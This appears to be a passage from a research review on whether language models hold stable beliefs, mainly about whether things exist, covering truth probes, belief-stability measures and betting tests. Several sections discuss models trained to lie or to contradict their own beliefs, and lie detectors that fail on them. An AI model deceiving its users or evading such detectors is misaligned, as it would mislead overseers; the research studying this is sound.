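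Spicker also describes the opposite mistake, citing Reddit users who reported that models denied "ununderstandable" is a word. It is very rare, but it follows the same rule as "unbelievable" and is easy to understand. If those reports are accurate, models relied on how familiar something seemed both when they rejected this word and when they accepted an emoji that doesn't exist.

### Recognising a name without believing in its bearer

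The familiarity signal doesn't show whether a model believes that something exists, because famous fictional names can be familiar too. A model can name the head of Hogwarts and its four houses, so Hogwarts would count as known under Ferrando and colleagues' rule of two correct facts. But the same model will normally describe the school as fictional.

Real things can also register as unknown. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often. In Brzezinka's steering experiment, Gemma-4 refused to describe 81% of the obscure real athletes and 64% of the invented ones before any steering. If refusing to describe an athlete expressed disbelief that the athlete existed, Gemma-4 would have disbelieved in the real athletes more often than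 the invented ones.

Researchers can easily confuse familiarity with existence when they train probes. If all the familiar names in the training set are real and all the unfamiliar ones are invented, a probe can score equally well by separating them on either property. Brzezinka partly avoided this problem by also comparing well-known people and places with obscure real ones. His probes separated these groups too, and since everything in both groups exists, the probes must have used something other than existence.

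A fuller test would need four kinds of name: famous real places like Canberra, famous fictional ones like Hogwarts, real villages that hardly anyone has written about, and invented villages. A probe that detects familiarity should group Hogwarts with Canberra and the real villages with the invented ones, whereas a probe that detects which places the model takes to exist should separate Hogwarts from Canberra. The second probe might not separate the real villages from the invented ones, because the model may have no information that distinguishes them.

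When a model denies that Hogwarts is a real school, it can draw on many texts that treat Hogwarts as fiction. With an invented term like "pericline circuit", it probably has only the fact that it doesn't recognise the name, which is weak evidence that the term is invented if most unrecognised names are real. A stable familiarity signal would therefore count against the view that nothing lies behind the model's answers, but it would support only "I don't know this term", not a hidden belief that the term is invented. Flatly denying that the term exists would go beyond that evidence, as would confidently defining it.

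## Whether an internal truth signal stays fixed when answers flip

If Gemini has a hidden belief that pericline circuits don't exist, something inside it should represent "Pericline circuits exist" as false both when it says they don't exist and when it defines them. A familiarity signal isn't enough to show this, because Hogwarts and Canberra are both familiar but only Canberra exists. Researchers have therefore looked for internal patterns that track whether a statement is true, and for signs that those patterns stay the same when the model's answer changes.

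A useful test of whether an internal truth signal stays fixed when answers flip has to compare different wordings, instructions or conversations. If the same prompt gets a yes in one session and a no in another because of sampling, the model's activations before the first word of the answer are identical in both, apart from rounding, so any signal at that point stays fixed whatever the model believes.

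### How researchers train a truth probe

A truth probe estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to train one. Researchers collect true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at the end of the statement, because these models pass information only forwards and the earlier words are processed before the rest arrives. A linear probe then calculates

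*P*(true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the estimates match the labels. The weights pick out a direction, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true.

To check that a probe hasn't just learned the vocabulary of one subject, researchers test it on a subject it wasn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with LLaMA 30B, using small neural networks as probes. The best probe they tested on scientific facts was right 83% of the time.

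*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a truthfulness probe as showing whether a model believes a statement, but the probe is trained on labels that record whether statements are true, not whether the model believes them. If the model had a false belief, training would push the probe to contradict it. A method that needed no labels would avoid this problem.

### Contrast-consistent search

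*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

To use it for existence, one would write "X exists" and "X does not exist" for many names and record the activations for each sentence. The next step is to subtract the average for all the "exists" sentences from each of them, and do the same for the "does not exist" sentences. Otherwise the probe could separate the two groups by detecting the word "not". The probe then gives the two sentences probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋, and training minimises the average of

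[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The consistency part, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence part, on the right, adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| "X exists" | "X does not exist" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
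| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom two rows give opposite verdicts but have the same total. The method therefore sorts names into two groups without determining which group names things that exist. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of verdicts to groups was more accurate, although they also describe a way to choose without labelled examples.

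The row with two probabilities of 0.5 is a bigger problem for existence questions. If a model has no information about whether a term is real, both probabilities should be 0.5, but the confidence part penalises that result. Training therefore favours a probe that gives a definite verdict even when the model is uncertain, so a definite verdict from this method is poor evidence that the model's credence is far from 0.5.

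Burns and colleagues tested six models, all older than ChatGPT, on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five of the models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The averages leave out the sixth model, which had already been trained on nine of the ten sets, including some of the test questions.

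They also tried to change the answers without changing what the model knew, by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence of a signal that holds steady while answers get worse, but it comes from one model, and the probe's average accuracy can stay the same while its verdicts on individual questions change.

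### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy this test perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of a question. For example, suppose a probe gives "X exists" a probability of 1 if the name is familiar and 0 if it isn't, and gives "X does not exist" the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total penalty is zero. Yet this probe would give "Hogwarts exists" a probability of 1. A probe that tracked whether the name has an even number of letters would score just as well.

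The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested what training finds in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search often learned to detect the added word, and its accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

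The Alice result matters for Gemini's reversals because a person who asks what a term means seems to think the term is real. A probe trained on such prompts could end up detecting the asker's apparent belief. Its output would then flip between "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?" even if the model had its own unchanging judgment.

### Negated statements

Probes trained on labelled statements have instead had trouble with negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%. A probe that fails on negation can't reliably show whether a model represents something as nonexistent.

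Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a repair in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They describe a statement's activations with a formula that *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also uses:

*x* = μ + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P.

Here μ is the average for the subject, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*_G marks truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements, while *t*_P marks it in opposite ways in the two.

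Replacing a false statement with a true one moves the activations by 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and by 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, which have opposing effects on its ratings of negated statements. If *t*_P has the stronger effect, the probe rates true negated statements below false ones, which could explain results worse than guessing. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate *t*_G. The resulting classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

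The repair may not work as well for obscure names. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single truth direction with a full linear probe in small models. The single direction did worse than the probe, and the gap grew with the share of facts the model couldn't produce.

### Why invented names need a third class

"The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" presupposes that Norminsk exists. It doesn't, so on Strawson's account the sentence is neither true nor false. Three-way probes have a third class for statements like this. In tests on 16 open models, one such probe, sAwMIL, detected a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood.

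"Norminsk exists" is different, because it is false if there is no such place. If a model has concluded that Norminsk is invented, the claim about its location should therefore get "neither" and the claim that it exists should get "false". If both claims get "neither", the model might just lack information.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) interpret the three classes as belief, disbelief and suspension of belief. This interpretation fits unfamiliar names but not famous fictions. A model may have no doubt that Bikini Bottom is made up, so "suspension of belief" wrongly describes its attitude.

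Some things, like a seahorse emoji, happen not to exist, while others, like a square circle, couldn't exist. An exploratory study from August 2026 looked for this difference in Gemma 3 4B, using 15 topics. In its answers, the model called 12 of 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions. But a probe for impossibility, applied to the model's activations, perfectly separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods on topics it hadn't trained on. The directions for truth and impossibility were almost unrelated. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes similar comparisons of commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences in several other models.

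The August result is tentative because it covers only 15 topics and one small model. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't train an existence probe on claims about square circles, which are logically impossible, and then use it on the claim that pericline circuits exist, which is at worst an ordinary falsehood.

### The P-StaT experiments

P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), by Dies and colleagues, is the most extensive comparison of probes and answers that uses invented names. It tests whether treating statements about invented things as true makes a model stop accepting real facts, such as that Surat is in India. It does not address whether the invented things exist.

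They tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. The fictional statements came from well-known stories, for example "Snozzberry is a type of berry." The synthetic ones used coined names, for example "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers." They modeled one set of coined names on the letter patterns of the real statements and another on those of the fictional statements, so odd spelling is unlikely to explain the results.

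In the prompting test, a model first judged each real fact as true, false or neither. It then judged the same facts again after a hundred fictional or synthetic statements. The retraction rate is

(facts accepted before but not after) / (facts accepted before),

and an answer of "neither" counts as a retraction.

For the probing test, Dies and colleagues trained a three-way probe on the activations for each statement. They then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true and calculated the retraction rate in the same way. The table gives the medians across models. There are two synthetic figures, one for each set of coined names, and two fictional figures, one for all the fictional statements and one for only those that are true in their stories.

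| Subject | Synthetic, by prompting | Fictional, by prompting | All kinds, by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.27 and 0.17 | below 0.02 |
| Word definitions | 0.49 and 0.67 | 0.34 and 0.29 | below 0.08 |

For medical treatments, the difference between synthetic and fictional statements was less clear, and the probe's rates were below 0.04.

The prompting and probing tests changed different things. In the prompting test, the hundred statements were in the context and could affect how the model processed the question. In the probing test, the activations stayed the same and only the probe's labels changed. The low rates in the probing test show that relabelling other statements barely moves the probe's boundary around the true ones. They don't show what happens inside a model when it stops accepting that Surat is in India, so they don't establish that the models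 kept their beliefs about cities while their answers changed. One could find out by applying the original probe, without retraining, to activations from the prompts that changed the answers.

The high rates from prompting are also hard to interpret. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might respond as if the conversation were about an imaginary world, where "neither" is a sensible answer about Surat.

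Models tended to retract claims that were ambiguous or obscure. Rare words such as "nard" and "ptomaine" were a recurring theme among the retracted claims in 15 of the 21 models. We would expect this if models had lower credences in those claims, although Dies and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

### The same fact with opposite answers

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, comes closer to testing the hidden-belief view. Each prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave a false answer to every rival in the test.

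The truth could still be read from the model's activations while it gave the wrong answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both ally and rival prompts, with the true value as the label, it scored 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained only on the ally prompts scored 0.006 on the rival prompts, but this doesn't show that the model's representation of the truth flipped along with its answer. The true value and the required answer are always the same with allies, so that probe could have learned to detect either one.

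Researchers testing models on questions about existence could easily make the same mistake by training a probe only on questions that the model answers correctly. They then couldn't tell whether the probe detects that a thing is real or that the answer will be "yes". The risk seems greatest just before the answer, where *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* takes its readings.

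Training a new probe for each condition can also make the truth signal appear to flip when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different sets of instructions. Probes trained separately for each set scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival prompts, but a single probe trained on another set of instructions scored at least 0.875 on all of them. For one set, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally prompts.

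The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. The question "What does pericline circuit mean?", by contrast, doesn't state whether the term is real. When the model had to infer the value, none of the model versions Jayabahu tested lied reliably, so that harder test gave no clear result.

Probes have done worse in more realistic settings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and applied eight existing probes to 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

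*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that read the reasoning reached 82% accuracy (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

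For ordinary knowledge, the supposed truth signal may mostly reflect the answer the model is going to give. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for correctness by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, using 50 questions. In all 36 combinations of 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, this direction was worse at picking the right answer than the best method based on the model's output.

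On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, the direction by contrast beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 percentage points. A model might therefore represent the truth about a popular misconception, such as the seahorse emoji, more accurately than its answers do. But the gap disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the answers of larger models become as accurate as the internal signal. The TruthfulQA result gives little reason to expect such a gap for invented technical terms, because they are not popular misconceptions.

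### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is like a belief to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone.

Accuracy means being right about what the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Truth probes often meet this standard for well-known facts, but in most test sets other properties, such as familiarity, correlate with truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. One kind of false answer had activations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers. A probe might therefore wrongly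 classify as true a confident definition of "pericline circuit" that the model built from what it knows about circuits.

Coherence requires the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, the opposite verdict when it is negated, and sensible verdicts on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd.

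This standard matters most for answer instability, and probes have done poorly on it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" that was almost perfect on the original questions but scored only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases, where 0.5 is guessing. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes often respond to context that is irrelevant to whether a statement is true. These failures could come from the probes themselves. Until they are fixed, a probe output that flips with the wording doesn't show that the model's belief has flipped.

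A representation is uniform if the same probe works for different subjects without adjustment. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect errors carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. The directions Armstrong and colleagues found were similar across the three knowledge benchmarks but nearly unrelated to the direction for TruthfulQA. A probe that works on claims about cities' locations therefore needs a separate check before anyone trusts it on claims about whether cities exist.

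The standard of use requires the model to use the representation when it generates text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports some evidence that models do this. Moving a premise's activations along a truth direction also moved the activations of statements that the premise supported or contradicted. So the direction seems to play a part in how models draw conclusions from earlier text.

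If a model must use a signal for it to count as a belief, the hidden-belief view faces a difficulty. Suppose a signal inside Gemini marks pericline circuits as unreal while Gemini writes a confident definition of them. The signal would be stable, but it wouldn't prevent the definition. The more often this happened, the less the signal would guide what Gemini does, and the less it would count as a belief by this standard. If it controlled direct answers but never definitions, it would be hard to distinguish from a belief that the model has only in some settings.

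### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have applied one fixed truth probe to the same invented name while a model's answer about its existence flips. Researchers could run this test on Gemma 3 12B, which is an open model. By the same calculation as for Gemini, it treated at least 572 of Jung and Gonen's 1,060 terms as real when asked what they meant but not when asked directly whether they existed.

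The probe would need training on statements such as "X is a real place" and "X is not a real place", with famous, obscure, fictional and invented names. Some training prompts should lead the model to answer correctly and others to go along with a falsehood, so that the truth and the model's answer sometimes differ. After training, the probe should stay fixed.

The researchers would ask Gemma whether each new term exists and, in a separate session, what it means. They would then add a sentence such as "A pericline circuit is a real kind of circuit" to a copy of each conversation and apply the probe at the end of that sentence. Applying it at the name wouldn't work if both prompts began with "Pericline circuit:", because the model's activations depend only on the text up to that point and would be identical whatever question followed.

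| After "Does it exist?" | After "What does it mean?" | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | A stable disbelief that the definition misreports |
| Neither | Neither | No verdict on whether the term is real |
| False | True | Different beliefs in different settings |
| Near the boundary | Near the boundary | A middling credence |

A reading near the boundary could also come from a bad probe, so the probe would first have to do well on obscure real terms. The "false, then true" pattern could mean the probe was detecting the answer the model was about to give, which is why the mixed training matters. If no probe gave sensible results on new names, that would suggest the model has no belief about them, though a better probe might still find one.

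Researchers could then steer the signal towards "real" and "not real" during both questions. If neither the direct answers nor the definitions changed, the probe would have found information that the model wasn't using. If steering towards "not real" made Gemma stop defining invented terms but keep defining obscure real ones it knows, the signal would be a much better candidate for a belief.

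## Whether an attributed belief predicts what the model does

If Gemini believes pericline circuits don't exist, it should turn down an even bet that they do, leave the term out of a glossary, and object if a parts list includes one. On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has a belief to the extent that predictions like these succeed, so researchers can test for belief without looking at activations.

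But a list of habits can describe Gemini's reversals without mentioning belief: Gemini doubts invented terms when someone asks about them directly, but often defines them on request. To add anything to that list, an attributed belief has to predict what Gemini will do in situations that nobody has tried.

### Predicting some answers from others

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran such a test on nine models. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact. Three were about how likely it was, and 13 required a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

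For most of the decisions, Smolin and Wilder gave the model one of three equivalent instructions. One was to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that maximises its expected score should act the same under all three.

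They then assumed that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes/no decision,

ln[*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] = α + β ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where α and β are constants for each kind of decision and β is positive. After fitting the constants on some cases, they took a new case, estimated *z* from some of the model's answers, and used it to predict the others.

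For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. If its answers about likelihood suggest that *z* is 0.3 for some patient, the formula gives a 75% chance that the model will recommend screening. If they suggest 0.1, the chance is 16%.

For the most capable models, the predictions put a random pair of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. They were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, constants fitted on two of the three wordings also accurately predicted the answers for the third. That is better evidence of belief than a good fit alone, because a list of habits wouldn't predict how a model responds to a new kind of instruction.

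Giving each case a second number didn't improve the predictions. If the models had used one belief to estimate probabilities and a conflicting one to make decisions, a second number should have helped, so this is some evidence against divided beliefs in these tasks. However, all 16 prompts openly raised the same question, told the model to reason first, and supplied the evidence. None took the answer for granted, the way "What does pericline circuit mean?" assumes that the term exists.

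Under the formula, a single credence could also produce Gemini's 6% and 42%. Gemini might call a term real only if its credence that the term exists is above 0.5, but define the term if that credence is above 0.1. Jung and Gonen's figures imply that Gemini affirmed 67 of 1,060 terms and defined 441. If one credence determined both answers without any randomness, Gemini would have defined all 67 of the terms it affirmed. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected number would be only about 28 (67 × 441 / 1,060).

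Anyone with the individual answers could count the overlap. An overlap near 28 would be strong evidence against a single credence, while one near 67 would be consistent with a single credence. However, a plausible-sounding name could also make both responses more likely without any belief being involved.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Older models did badly on a similar test. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's belief from its stated probability or its token probabilities. Then they showed the model a market price and told it to bet.

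A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet on it if the market gives it 0.45. No model bet in line with its own beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against their own beliefs.

The sizes of the bets were wrong too. In one version, the models had to maximise the expected logarithm of their money. Someone whose probability *p* is higher than the market's probability *m* should then stake a share

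(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

of their money on yes. With *p* = 0.554 and *m* = 0.454, that is 18.3%. Most models' bets were further from the right amount, on average, than if they had bet nothing.

In a simpler test, Pal and colleagues offered the models bets on a fair coin at prices that favoured one side, and every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side. The models' bets on the Metaculus questions also mostly agreed with each other when the goal changed. So something fairly steady other than the belief the researchers had measured guided the bets.

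The models may have bet against their stated beliefs because the betting prompt told them to form their own estimate after showing them the market price, and a fresh round of reasoning may have led to a different estimate. Treating the price as evidence can't explain these bets, because it might move a sensible bettor's estimate towards the price but not past it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A belief measured in one session may therefore predict a bet in another session poorly.

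The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also treated equivalent instructions differently, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. These effects were largely absent in their strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder also fit separate constants for each decision, so a model that is always too cautious about bets still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues would count some of that model's bets as contradicting its beliefs.

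Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But a model's decisions can still use information that its stated probability leaves out. For example, a model might give two groups of patients the same 10% chance of being ill but recommend a test for only one group, which then turns out to be ill more often. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found this pattern in medical diagnosis, although the gap was relatively small for the strongest models. This is a mild version of what the hidden-belief view predicts.

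### Graded belief stability

A model can be equally confident of two claims and still give one up more easily. Dies and colleagues propose a measure of this called graded belief stability. It takes a claim *P* that the model believes and considers it alongside every other statement *x* in a set that the model doesn't disbelieve, including those on which it suspends judgment. The stability of *P* is

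γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which the probability of *P* given *x* is above *t*) / (number of *x*),

where *t* is the lowest probability that the model gives to anything it believes. To estimate the probability of *P* given *x*, Dies and colleagues run the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" through the model and apply a probe to its activations.

In a made-up example, a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" each a probability of 0.9, and *t* is 0.6. The model has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden.

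| Given that... | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | – |
| Surat is in India | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Stability | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The belief about Oslo is less stable because the model still takes seriously something that would overturn it.

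Dies and colleagues measured the stability of beliefs in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments. A claim's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models.

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities. The model judged each claim true or false, and then a user disagreed with it three times. After each challenge, the researchers recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved. On average, it moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

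The effect was small, though, with a median difference in movement of between one and three percentage points, depending on the subject. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below it. The 36 results aren't independent, because the models judged claims from the same three collections. Movement in either direction counted, so a belief could score as less resilient because the model became more confident of it.

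This is still useful for existence questions, because it suggests that some reversals can be predicted from the other claims a model accepts. But the beliefs tested were about where a city is or what a drug treats, and nobody has yet measured the stability of a belief that something exists.

### Consistency with neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used a simpler measure that needs no probe. They asked a model about a fact and also about several related facts. If the model gets the main question right with frequency *p*₀ and the *m* related ones right with frequencies *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, its score is

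*p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

A model that always gets the main question right, and gets four related questions right 100%, 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, scores about 0.77. Someone who knows who held an office in 2012 because they know that person's career should score well, unlike someone who has memorised one sentence. The score reflects a modest version of Davidson's requirement that beliefs combine with other beliefs.

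Xu and colleagues began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. So even if a model gives the same answer every time it is asked, it may not give that answer in a different context.

The related facts helped to predict which answers would survive. In a milder test, the same model's accuracy fell by 17.6% on roughly the highest-scoring third of facts and by 28.8% on the lowest-scoring ones. The other three models showed a similar gap. The gap didn't clearly change with size in a family of models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so scale alone doesn't seem to make isolated facts as secure as well-connected ones.

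The score counts only right answers, so it can't detect a false belief even when the model's answers are consistent with it. A version for existence questions could instead count answers that agree with the model's first answer. For example, if a model says that bixonimania is a disease, the test could check whether it also says that doctors diagnose it and that some patients have it. A model that calls bixonimania a disease but answers no to the other two questions is probably repeating a phrase.

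### What conversation does to an answer

Much of the pressure on a chatbot to change its answers comes without evidence. The "Think again" experiment by He and colleagues showed the effect of such pressure on an old Gemini model, and they found large differences between models. When they told Claude 3.5 Haiku "You are wrong" and reworded the question each time, its accuracy on mathematical problems fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. Under the same treatment, GPT-4o's accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%.

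On a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy instead rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 10%. He and colleagues suggest that the model may have been switching between guesses at random. If most first answers are wrong, random switching will correct more answers than it spoils.

Asking a model to reflect can also help after something has misled it. In Xu and colleagues' milder test, asking Qwen3 to reconsider reduced the drop on the least connected facts from 28.8% to 16.0%. Reconsidering seems to help more when outside pressure has distorted the first answer than when that answer was already the model's best attempt.

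If models have credences, they should be more likely to defend answers they are more confident of. Pal and colleagues tested this by challenging models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. GPT-4o kept 57% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 24% and 10%. All seven models kept right answers more often than wrong ones, which would be surprising if their answers didn't reflect any credences.

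They also measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the share of answers a model kept rose with its confidence. GPT-4o scored 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by repeating the question, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities. So whether Llama is more likely to keep the answers it believes more strongly depends on which measurement we take to be its credence.

Longer conversations can change more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. Before and after ten rounds, the researchers asked each model to choose a side and gave it tasks in which its choice of action implied one. The table shows how often the stated side and the implied side changed.

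| Model | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

The models' actions changed along with their stated positions, so they weren't only saying what their opponents wanted to hear. But the two changed at different rates, and Claude's actions changed more often than its stated positions. In a related test with one-sided persuasion, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

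GPT-5's 54.7% is a figure about values, not the chance that it will change its mind about whether a battle took place. A thoughtful person might also switch sides on a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument. The risky requests were ones that one model had accepted and another had refused, so they were contested from the start. Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts, which changed Grok 4's stated positions on 27.2% of questions, but the questions were about policy.

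The other results here are about facts, except for an opinion survey that He and colleagues included. The factual results bear more directly on existence, although none of these experiments asked whether something exists.

### When a false answer is a lie

A lie has to contradict something the speaker believes, so *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that a lie detector should look for statements the model believes are false. ChatGPT was probably not lying when it wrongly denied Maduro's capture, since it did so because its training data ended before the capture happened.

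Whether Gemini lies when it defines a pericline circuit depends on which view of its beliefs is right. If Gemini firmly believes the circuit doesn't exist, it may be lying or playing along. If it has different beliefs in different settings, both of its answers could be sincere. If it is only moderately confident that the circuit exists, it overstates its confidence by defining it. If it has no belief about the term, the definition is neither a lie nor a sincere report.

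Inconsistent answers are a practical problem for honesty tests. A test might ask a model a neutral question, ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and count a lie if the answers differ. If the model says yes 70% of the time in both situations, the reason to lie has had no effect, but the test will still count a lie 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

Testers can avoid most of these false alarms by asking the neutral question ten times, in different wordings, and keeping only the items that get the same answer every time. If the answers are independent, an item with a 70% chance of yes on each asking will pass about 3% of the time, and one with a 99% chance will pass about 90% of the time. This filter will discard most obscure names, so testers will learn little about honesty on them.

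As Xu and colleagues' 995 facts show, stable answers to neutral questions aren't quite enough to establish that a model is lying when it later answers differently. The new context might have changed its belief, even if its earlier answers were perfectly stable. A better test would compare the model's answers in two contexts that contain the same information, only one of which gives it a reason to lie. For instance, it could read a catalogue that lists pericline circuits and then act as either the seller or an independent inspector. If it vouches for the circuits only as the seller, the catalogue hasn't simply convinced it that they exist.

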